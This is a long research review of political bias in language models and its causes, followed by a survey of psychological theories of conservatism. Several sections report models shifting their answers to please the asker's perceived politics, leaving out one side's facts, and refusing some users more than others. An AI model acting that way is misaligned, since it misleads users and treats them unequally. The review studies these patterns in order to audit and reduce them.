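All six models shifted further right than left. If the two introductions had equal effects, all six would shift further in the same direction only 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a ceiling could still explain the pattern because it would affect all six models in the same way.

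The researchers also found that models with a stronger left lean at baseline moved further right for the conservative questioner (a correlation of 0.80). They argue that a model with firm convictions should have moved less. But a model that starts further left also has more room to move right, and the researchers themselves say that such a ceiling predicts this correlation. How far a model leans may also be unrelated to how firmly it holds its position.

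Six models are also too few to measure a correlation well. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so there might be no relationship. The baselines were within seven percentage points of each other on the partisan questions, so the result depends on small differences between models.

### Asking the model about the asker

The main evidence that the models assume a liberal asker comes from a test in which they had to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before answering each of the 30 questions. When the asker was not introduced, they named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. In a separate test, 94% of 353 descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

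These replies are weak evidence about why the models answered as they did. If a teacher asks pupils which answer the examiner wants, most will name the one they think is correct, but that doesn't mean they chose it to please the examiner. Similarly, if training has made the Democratic option a model's most likely answer, the model may name it both as its own view and as what the asker wants. A model's account of its reasons can also differ from the computation that produced the answer, as Törnberg and Schimmel point out.

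The replies are also somewhat inconsistent. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), models rated the unidentified asker 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. It would be odd for a political moderate to want the Democratic answer to three quarters of the most partisan questions.

The large shift for a conservative asker also does not show that the baseline lean is an artefact. Someone who plays down their politics at dinner with conservative in-laws still has political views. Their behaviour at dinner shows how far they will adjust, but not what they would say to a stranger. To show that the lean is an artefact, researchers would need a prompt that leads the model to assume nothing about the asker, but any prompt may suggest something about its author. The paper does not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt.

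### Whether other studies find the same asymmetry

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in different models. They put a short biography before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, giving the user's race, gender, age, education and politics. Stated politics had by far the largest effect. In six of eight models, a liberal user shifted the answers more than a conservative user did, compared with an ideologically neutral one. GPT-6 Luna's answers, for instance, moved 0.51 points in the liberal direction for a liberal user and 0.17 points in the conservative direction for a conservative user, on a five-point scale.

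The different comparison point could explain this. If models treat an unidentified asker as liberal by default, describing the user as neutral would remove that default and give the word "liberal" more effect. But election-survey questions may also leave more room to move left than the 500 most partisan poll questions do. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that models don't always accommodate conservatives more than liberals.

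A debate experiment suggests that models also have a tendency of their own. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), simulated users tried to persuade models of progressive or conservative positions. Models adopted conservative positions 37.0% of the time when the user was left-wing, but only 10.8% when the user was on the radical right. Simply agreeing with the user would not produce this gap. However, users defended the same position with arguments typical of their own side, so the models may have responded to the arguments rather than to the users.

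### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user can reveal a political identity or an opinion without revealing the other. Fu, Meng and colleagues separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026). They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item that gave evidence for both sides. One item reported that a higher minimum wage had raised low-paid workers' hourly earnings by 20%, but that 12% of small businesses had moved to neighbouring areas.

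Thirteen models commented on these items under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a political identity, with a first-person opinion, and with both. The identities were the nine groups in Pew's 2021 typology. Three models, including two of the thirteen, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers then measured the gap between each model's rightward and leftward shifts.

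| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means Kimi moved away from the user's opinion, becoming more left-wing when the user argued for the right. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to the user's identity tended to respond less to the user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A sycophancy test based only on stated opinions would therefore miss how strongly Kimi reacts to a user's political identity.

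Together, the two signals moved the models by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, whereas their separate effects summed to 6.6 to 10.5 points. When the signals conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. For example, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right for a user described as a Committed Conservative who had just made a left-wing argument.

The user's identity may also have a less visible effect, which is to make models leave out relevant facts. The judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts when the models had no information about the user, compared with 20% when they were given the user's identity and 28% when they were given the user's opinion.

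The study probably overstates how much models infer from identity alone, because it gave them a full paragraph about the user's group rather than just a label. The paragraph for Faith and Flag Conservatives says that the group is restrictive on abortion and prefers military strength to diplomacy, which tells a model many of the user's likely opinions. The scores are also imprecise, as the judges' ratings correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments. Neither problem easily explains the study's most useful result, that the models' rankings nearly reversed between the two conditions.

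### What an audit should report

A single score describes how a model answers one kind of asker, and most users are not researchers giving it a multiple-choice test. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how the results change. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues want audits to report both a model's initial position and how easily that position shifts.

Timoneda shows why studies should also report refusals. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed their views in small talk, then asked a political question and pressed twice for an answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when given no information about the user. Its averages ranged from 8.40 for strongly liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, a similar shift in each direction.

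Gemma 4 refused to take a position on abortion in all 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. An audit that scored refusals as a neutral 5 would place both models near the centre and miss Claude's unequal treatment of users.

How much a model adapts its answer to the user also depends on the topic. All six systems condemned Nazism whoever was asking, and most gave climate sceptics the same answer as everyone else. Grok 4.3 was the main exception. Its average agreement with the climate consensus was 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical.

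A useful audit would therefore report, for both contested and settled topics:

- the model's position when the asker gives no information, and its position for left-wing, right-wing and non-partisan askers;
- how often it refuses each kind of asker;
- the separate effects of a stated identity and a stated opinion.

Auditors would also have to repeat the test for each new version. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so a single score would have shown little change.

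## What safety tuning itself changes

The audits described so far mostly tested finished assistants, so they can't show where in training the lean began. To find out whether safety tuning causes it, researchers would need to know how the same model would have answered without that tuning. The nearest substitute is the base model, which has only been pretrained. Meta, Alibaba and others release both the base and finished versions of some models, and the two share a design and pretraining text. If both answer the same questions in the same format, any systematic difference must come from something in the later training.

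Safety examples are only one possible cause of a shift in a model's political score, because tuning also teaches the model to follow instructions and keep to a format. Learning to answer questions can shift the score on its own. Suppose a base model treats only 40% of two-option test items as questions. It picks the left-wing option on 80% of those and answers the rest at random, so overall it picks the left-wing option 62% of the time (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%). Tuning that taught it only to answer questions would raise the figure to 80%, which would look like a clear shift to the left even though none of the training examples had any political content.

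### Early comparisons

Perez, Ringer and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write the test, including statements that a liberal or a conservative would agree with, and people checked a sample. According to an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, RLHF made the models more likely to endorse both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for liberal ones, so the models moved left overall.

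Much of both increases may be a general readiness to agree, which a formula like Faulborn's would cancel out. The difference between the two increases is the political part. The essay's explanation is that raters rewarded nice, helpful answers, and the models learned to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would, including questions no rater had seen. It also notes that the researchers seem to have rewarded only helpfulness, counting honesty as part of it, and not harmlessness. If so, a model can move left without any training aimed at harmful output.

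In a larger study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Nearly all the tests placed the conversational models left of centre; the exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrists. On the Political Compass, the conversational models averaged −3.7 for economics and −4.2 for social questions. The base models scored close to the centre on most tests, about where random answers would have put them.

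Many of the base models' answers were not much better than random. On average, 42% of their responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the conversational models, even though the prompts could end with a phrase such as "I select the answer:". GPT-3.5 matched the responses to the tests' options. On a sample of base-model responses, it agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time (kappa 0.41). For conversational models, the kappa was 0.91. Rozado therefore called the base-model result inconclusive. A lean from pretraining might become visible only once a model can answer questions, as in the example above.

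Rozado also showed that further training can be used to shift a model's politics deliberately. A version of GPT-3.5 that Rozado trained on about 32,000 snippets of right-leaning text moved right on the tests, and a version trained on left-leaning text moved left. But this doesn't show that ordinary tuning, which has other aims, has the same effect.

### Three pairs of models on an American survey

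Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with base models that answer more coherently. They gave the election-survey questions to both versions of three models, five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. Scores are on the scale where strong Democrats average about −3.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
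| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models were within about a point of voters who identify with neither party, except for Llama on the 2022 survey. After tuning, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. The researchers conclude that tuning introduced the lean or substantially amplified it.

It is more accurate to say that tuning amplified Llama's political leaning than that it introduced it. The base version scored −1.73 on the 2022 survey, between weak and strong Democrats, which put it nearly two thirds as far from zero as the tuned version.

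Changing the order of the options was a useful check. The base version of a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, chose whichever word came first on every item, so the researchers dropped it. The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. This makes the result much stronger than Rozado's. But changing the order can't detect a model that tends to support whatever proposal it reads. Such a model could score near the centre simply because some proposals are liberal and some conservative.

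The researchers also report that tuning made the answers more consistent. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while only roughly one in five of the tuned models' answers was conservative, making them about as one-sided as strong partisans. The researchers' measure of consistency depends only on the share of conservative answers, so the increase mostly reflects the same shift to the left.

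### What was already there before tuning

A study of Olmo 3 attributes more of the model's political leaning to pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares the stances of the 7B model at several stages of training, using 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The researchers collected 2,160 answers to each statement under varied wordings, some negated or reversed. The base model already leaned the same way as its tuned successors on the eight policy issues, although its stances were weaker and two were not statistically significant.

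The researchers also sampled documents from the training data and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When the labels differed, one of the two models broke the tie.

| Olmo 3 training data | Share with a political lean | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining | 4.9% | 1.7 |
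| Supervised examples | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The tuning data contain proportionally less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is much more one-sided. The true imbalance could be larger, because the classifiers used to measure this recognised only 59% of the left-leaning news articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones when tested on articles that people had already labelled.

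Across the eight issues, the stances in the main pretraining data correlated at 0.92 with the base model's stances. After supervised training, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in that stage's data. The researchers infer that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. However, a correlation reflects the pattern across issues and doesn't measure the size of the stances. If tuning doubled every stance, the correlation would stay the same. The Olmo results are therefore compatible with Aldahoul's. Pretraining may supply the direction on most issues, and tuning may make the lean much stronger.

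None of this proves that political documents in the tuning data cause the change. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's positions on 32 Supreme Court cases and its tuning data. But the researchers found relevant supervised examples for only 15 of the cases and preference data for only 10, so they had little chance of detecting a correlation.

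### Inside one small model

Tam's study of Llama 3.1 8B seems to contradict these results, since the tuned version completed political sentences with balanced summaries. Tam also examined what tuning had done to the model's internal representation of the two American parties.

The first tool was a linear probe, which predicts a property of a text from a model's internal numbers. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents its current state as 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Tam trained the weights on 190,491 tweets from members of Congress so that Republican tweets would get higher totals than Democratic ones. At layer 18, a random Republican tweet outscored a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

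Tam then used the probe on the 84 unfinished sentences. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned model. This narrower range is the compression the paper describes. For example, sentences about the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, a liberal advocacy group, received very different scores before tuning and similar ones afterwards.

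The tuned model's scores clustered at 0.17, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. To find out why, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in this case 64 out of 32,768. People can often work out what an entry, called a feature, stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. About two thirds of the 0.17 was a constant that came from the congressional tweets. The largest contribution from any single feature came from one that responds to formal writing with numbered points, which was more common in Republican tweets. The probe was therefore partly detecting the tuned model's frequent use of lists.

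Tam also identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. These features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the tuned one. When Tam added the anti-Biden feature while the models were writing about federal diversity programmes, the base model called the programmes "a joke", while the tuned model kept describing their purpose.

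Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but severs its connection to the output. "Severs" is probably too strong, because in earlier work Tam got partisan text by pushing the tuned model along the probe's whole partisan direction, so some connection remains. Tam also notes that adding a feature moved the partisan score equally in both models, but this would be true of any model, because adding a fixed set of numbers always changes the score by the same amount.

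The compression is also uncertain because Tam trained the probe only on the tuned version, and tuning may change what the model's internal numbers represent. The probe's weights separate the parties in the tuned version but might pick up something else in the base model, so Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Training a separate probe for each version would show how much of the compression is real. The balanced text is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on the probe, though it still comes from one small model.

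### How tuning can produce both balance and a lean

The two studies agree more than they first appear to, because the base models in both seem to express a mixture of political viewpoints. Tam's base model wrote partisan text in both directions, depending on the sentence. Aldahoul's base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so their average was near the middle.

After tuning, the model answers in a single voice. It can set out both sides when it has room to explain and still lean left when it has to choose, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the Washington Post's questions. To check this directly, one would give the same items to one model before and after tuning, once as a forced choice and once as a request for free text. Neither study did this, and their Llama models were of different sizes.

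Under this explanation, a near-centre score before tuning also means something different from balance after tuning. A base model can score near the centre by giving partisan answers from both sides, but a reader who sees only one of those answers still gets a partisan one.

### Which stage sets the stance

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show how its answers changed during tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tuned small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tested them repeatedly along the way with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each free-text response as supporting, opposing or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 92 of 100 sampled cases.

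Supervised training changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's models, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points in the smaller Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts match the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People use both sets to teach general instruction-following, not politics.

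The researchers next tried preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The Anthropic collection is as close to pure safety data as public preference data get. The researchers report minimal or no change from either dataset, but their own figures show that one training method using UltraFeedback raised support on climate change by 27 points. Most of the changes, though, were smaller than those from supervised training on WildChat.

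This seems to be because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same political stance and differ in length, tone or style. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, direct preference optimisation did shift the models' stances. It strengthened support for immigration where supervised training had already produced some support, but moved the models only partway towards opposition.

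These results count against the idea that RLHF on harmlessness is the main source of the lean, at least for small models and public data. A company whose raters compare answers with opposing stances could get a different result. The WildChat models also show why safety tuning is hard to separate from the rest of tuning. They learned neutrality by copying a model that OpenAI had already tuned for safety, so a model can pick up the effects of safety tuning from data that nobody labelled as safety data. Rozado suggested that the lean itself might have spread in a similar way, from ChatGPT to other models trained on its answers.

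### How narrow training spreads

Only a small part of the tuning data is about politics, so a large political shift requires models to generalise from a few topics to many. Models do this readily in controlled experiments.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. In each run, the correct answer always favoured one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The researchers excluded all questions about work and family from training. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions, including those about work and family, and increasingly took that side in free text too. This happened even when the model initially leaned the other way.

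With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to that side. Outright refusal explained a small part of the decline. Short training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the models' default position mostly unchanged. A model's default position is therefore partly separate from its ability to argue for others, and tuning can damage either.

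*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tests the same kind of spread in politics. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions from a free-market viewpoint and again from a left-leaning one. The answers were in dry academic prose and didn't mention parties or politicians. They then trained GPT-4.1 on one set or the other and asked it about unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment. A judge model scored each answer on a left-right scale from 0 to 1.

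| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | 200 | 0.186 right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 left |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 62 | 0.135 right |
| Business advice, left-leaning | 62 | 0.131 left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 left |

The right-trained models even became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, and the left-trained models to turn left, which suggests that some of the spread is a crude association between words. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt also shifted the untrained model's answers the same way, but outside economics the shift was usually much smaller than after training.

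The workplace result is the most relevant to safety tuning. Fifty pieces of advice on hiring, performance reviews and office conflicts moved the model almost as far left as 200 answers on left-leaning economics. Safety data also deal with discrimination and respectful treatment, so they could plausibly have a similar effect. The experiment didn't test this, and it made a shift more likely than a real safety stage would, because it trained the models only on the narrow data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of generic assistant data, the left-trained economics model kept about half its shift, and the right-trained one kept a significant shift on only two of ten topics. Safety prompts make up a twentieth of the Olmo 3 chat model's supervised data.

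Other checks also point to smaller effects. The same economics data shifted Google's Gemma 3 12B by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Some of the more alarming outputs may reflect weaker resistance to leading questions rather than a new ideology. The free-market model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, but it rose slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.31, on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views.

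A third set of economics answers, meant to be balanced, moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started. The researchers take this as a sign that even balanced economics has right-wing associations for the model. It could equally mean that GPT-4.1 began on the left and the balanced examples moved it towards the middle.

How the spread happens inside a model is less clear. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neuron activity in four models before and after fine-tuning on six political topics. It distinguishes neurons tied to one topic from "general political neurons", which would let training on one topic affect the others.

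### Training a model to treat both sides alike

If a small amount of data can create a slant, a small amount might also reduce one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports an attempt on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. It addresses unequal treatment of matched requests. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and gave a shorter critique of particular laws and movements.

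The method uses reinforcement learning with about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, the model earns reward for being directly helpful. On the rest, the reward is a product:

reward = balance × helpfulness

The balance term is highest when a grader places the answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample text. The reward multiplies balance by helpfulness, so a refusal, which has zero helpfulness, gets no reward even if it is perfectly balanced. A helpful essay still loses reward if it is slanted.

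| Test | Before | After | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar framing of both sides | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| "Helpfulness consistency" | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name. The researchers score each answer separately and average the scores, so a model that always helped the left and never helped the right would get 50%, the same as one that gave both sides half-helpful answers. The rise to 95.1% therefore mainly shows that the model stopped hedging. Still, an average that high leaves little room for unequal treatment, since the averages for the two sides could differ by at most about ten points. The result on Anthropic's test is more convincing because the test compares the two sides directly and uses prompts that differ considerably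 from the training prompts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sample texts and graded the answers during training, while GPT-5.5 graded the final results. Using a different final grader reduces the risk that the model only learned to write answers that one grader scores highly. The sample texts may still have been lopsided, in which case the model learned a lopsided midpoint. The prompts were also about American or Western subjects, and each was a single question with no surrounding conversation.

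The paper is less clear about whether the training changed the model's own policy preferences. According to one passage, they became more centrist; according to another, they stayed within the same range as before. Either way, the training mainly changed how the model treats requests. A company could use this method to make an assistant much fairer in everyday writing without changing its score much on a forced-choice questionnaire.

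### Isolating the safety part

The before-and-after studies support the claim that tuning as a whole moves models left on forced-choice questions, but they don't show how much of the movement comes from safety examples. Measuring that requires comparing models that differ only in harmlessness training, like the ones Bai, Jones and colleagues trained in 2022.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) uses this design on three small, old base models. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 1% of unsafe requests. Adding the harmlessness data raised that rate considerably, but the models also refused safe requests more often. That could matter politically if the safe requests they refuse are mostly about certain groups, but the paper reports refusals, not political leaning.

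A better way to test base models would help too. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need the model to answer a question. The text assigns a harmless task to one side of a coin and a harmful task to the other, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two outcomes. They vary which task comes first and which gets heads, so a bias towards the word "heads" cancels out. A tuned model favoured the harmless outcome, but its base model did not. A similar test with a left-wing and a right-wing policy in place of the tasks could compare political preferences before and after tuning without penalising the base model for answering questions poorly.

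Olmo 3 would be a good subject for the full experiment, because its data and its intermediate versions are public. Starting from the same base model, researchers could train several versions of the chat model:

- one on the usual data without the safety prompts;
- one on the usual data with them;
- one with the same number of ordinary, non-political prompts in their place;
- one with safety prompts about weapons and malware, but none about race, religion or gender.

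If the version with all the safety prompts leaned further left than the one with ordinary prompts, the safety examples would be the cause. If the version with only weapons and malware prompts did not lean further left, the cause would more likely be the examples about social groups than the habit of refusing. Each version would need both forced-choice and free-text tests, and several training runs because small differences could arise by chance. Honesty data would need a similar comparison, because Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that training reward models on truthfulness datasets tends to make them lean left.

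Even this experiment could underestimate the effect of safety tuning. Other language models, probably tuned for safety themselves, wrote many of the preferred answers in Olmo 3's data. Removing the safety prompts would leave those answers and any political lean in them.

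## Psychological theories of why people lean left or right

Fifty pieces of workplace advice moved GPT-4.1 to the left on unrelated topics, and the training studies don't fully explain why views on such different matters move together. Psychologists have long asked a similar question about people, such as why Americans who want stricter abortion laws also tend to want lower taxes. Their theories trace political views to nonpolitical needs and traits. Researchers have since used these theories to predict how models will lean. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, expected tuned models to lean left partly because psychologists associate conservatism with prejudice, and Hagendorff relies on similar findings.

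Most of the evidence consists of correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If a trait and people's politics both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 between the trait and conservatism means that someone in the upper half on the trait has about a 55% chance of being in the more conservative half of the population. The chance rises to about 60% at a correlation of 0.30 and 67% at 0.50.

### Conservatism as a way of managing uncertainty and threat

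The most influential theory comes from Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003), in *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*. They argue that conservatism has two core elements, resistance to change and the justification of inequality, and that both help people manage uncertainty and threat. Familiar customs are predictable, and people in a stable hierarchy know their position. Someone who dislikes ambiguity or fears danger should therefore find conservative ideas reassuring. The need to manage uncertainty and threat varies between situations as well as between people, so a frightening event should also move people to the right.

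The two elements don't have to go together, but historically they usually have. Jost and Amodio (2012) explain that most traditional societies were unequal, so people who defended tradition were usually defending inequality too.

In 2003, Jost and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 88 samples from 12 countries, with 22,818 cases. They found that conservatism correlated most strongly with anxiety about death (0.50). It also correlated with dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity (0.34), needs for order and closure (0.26), and fear of threat and loss (0.18).

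Even if the theory is right, it doesn't make conservatism mistaken. Someone may lock the door every night out of anxiety and still live on a street with burglars. In *Political Opinion, Not Pathology*, Jost, Glaser and Sulloway themselves wrote that political views should be judged by their arguments and their fit with the facts.

Greenberg and Jonas, in *Psychological Motives and Political Orientation*, objected that any rigid ideology could meet these needs. They pointed to communism, which offered its followers certainty and order while claiming to abolish inequality. On their view, these needs should predict extremism on both the left and the right.

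### Security and the economy

A need for security could also lead people to want a generous welfare state. Ariel Malka and colleagues tested this with data from 51 countries in *Do needs for security and certainty predict cultural and economic conservatism?* (2014). People who valued conformity, security and tradition over independence and excitement were reliably more conservative on cultural issues but, on average, further left on economic ones. For example, a factory worker worried about the future may well want both less immigration and a safer pension.

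Malka and Soto (2015) explain the economic result by two opposing influences. The need for security draws people towards economic protection. But in many countries the party that defends tradition also favours free markets, and people who follow politics learn which economic views are supposed to go with their cultural ones. The 2014 data fit this account, because the link between security values and left-wing economics was weaker among people more engaged in politics.

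The combination of right-wing cultural and economic views that Americans call conservative is also less common than the theory suggests. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined surveys from 99 countries and found that the two correlated negatively more often than positively. This is a serious problem for the claim that one set of needs produces both. The theory works better as an explanation of cultural conservatism alone.

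### Are conservatives more rigid?

A later and much larger meta-analysis by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2022) also found weaker links than Jost's team had. It combined about 700 correlations between conservatism and various kinds of mental rigidity, from more than 180,000 people in 35 countries. Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions*, report that the average correlation was only 0.13. The correlations varied so much that a new study would be as likely to find a weak negative link as a strong positive one. Social conservatism was reliably associated with rigidity, but the link with economic conservatism was small and, outside the United States, not statistically significant.

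The link was also weaker when researchers tested people (about 0.07), using tasks such as puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, than when they asked people to describe themselves (about 0.16). Overlapping questions may account for some of the higher figure. One older conservatism scale asks about modern art, jazz and horoscopes as well as the death penalty and socialism, so disliking unfamiliar things makes a person's score more conservative.

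In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers with opposing views designed a test together to try to settle whether people on the right are more rigid than people on the left. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

In two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant rated only one statement from a pair, read that university research supported it, and then rated it again.

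In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. Individuals varied so widely that a randomly chosen conservative would have moved less than a randomly chosen liberal only about 53% of the time. In the second study, which recruited extra participants with extreme views, extremism predicted rigidity slightly better than conservatism did, as Greenberg and Jonas would expect. But this effect was also tiny, with people one standard deviation more extreme moving 1.0 to 1.5 points less on average.

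Even the small difference between liberals and conservatives may reflect trust in the sources rather than rigidity. The researchers chose sources that both sides trusted to a similar degree, but allowed correlations of up to 0.20 between conservatism and trust. If conservatives trusted these universities slightly less, they would have had a reason to change their views less.

### Threat and the body

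In 2008, Oxley and colleagues reported apparent biological evidence for the link between conservatism and threat. They showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on someone's face, and measured how much their skin conductance rose as they sweated. People with more conservative views on issues such as military spending and immigration reacted more strongly.

In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020), Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 202 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. They also ran variations with 352 Americans and 81 Dutch participants. None of the results supported the original conclusion.

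The Nebraska study had inspired Bakker and colleagues to begin similar research in their own laboratories, but its sample of 46 people was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study would detect it only about one time in ten, and the estimate would then be about three times the true value. With 202 people, a study would almost never miss a correlation of 0.30.

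*Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?* (Dong, Lucifora and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of conservatism and sensitivity to threat and counted 11 in favour of a link. But this count gives a laboratory study of 46 people the same weight as a survey of 60,378. The physiological evidence is also weaker than the count suggests. Four teams in the review tried to repeat the skin-conductance result, and only one found it, in its American sample but not its Danish one.

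Surveys and experiments suggest that people on the left and right differ more in which threats worry them than in how fearful they are in general. In the survey of 60,378 people in 56 countries, Brandt and colleagues found that right-wing views were associated with six types of threat and left-wing views with nine. Worry about violence tended to go with right-wing cultural views, and worry about economic hardship with left-wing economic ones. In experiments, reminding people of pollution or poor access to health care has increased support for liberal policies.

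### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory explains political disagreement by differences in what people consider morally important. It holds that moral judgment rests on intuitions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which evolved because they helped people live in groups. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek found that liberals gave more weight to harm and fairness than to the other three, while conservatives weighted all five more equally.

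The researchers found this pattern with four methods. People rated how relevant various concerns were to right and wrong, judged moral statements and scenarios, and considered trading away something sacred. The researchers also counted words related to each foundation in religious sermons. This variety strengthens the original work, because a flaw in one questionnaire could not have produced all four results.

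Most later studies have relied on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Half of its 30 items are about how relevant a concern is, and half are about agreement with moral opinions. The score for each foundation is the average of the answers to its items. The table gives an example item for each, shortened from *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*. The correlations come from *Moral foundations and political orientation*, a meta-analysis by Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2020), and the last column converts them into percentages as before.

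| Foundation | Example statement | Correlation with conservatism | High scorers in the more conservative half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Killing a human being is never right | −0.15 | 45% |
| Fairness | Laws should above all treat everyone fairly | −0.22 | 43% |
| Loyalty | Stay loyal to relatives who have done wrong | 0.29 | 59% |
| Authority | Men and women have different roles in society | 0.37 | 62% |
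| Purity | Disgusting acts are wrong even if harmless | 0.37 | 62% |

Conservatives differ from liberals mainly in giving more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Concern about harm barely separates the two sides. People often summarise moral foundations theory as saying that liberals care about harm and conservatives about authority, but the figures only weakly support the first half of that summary.

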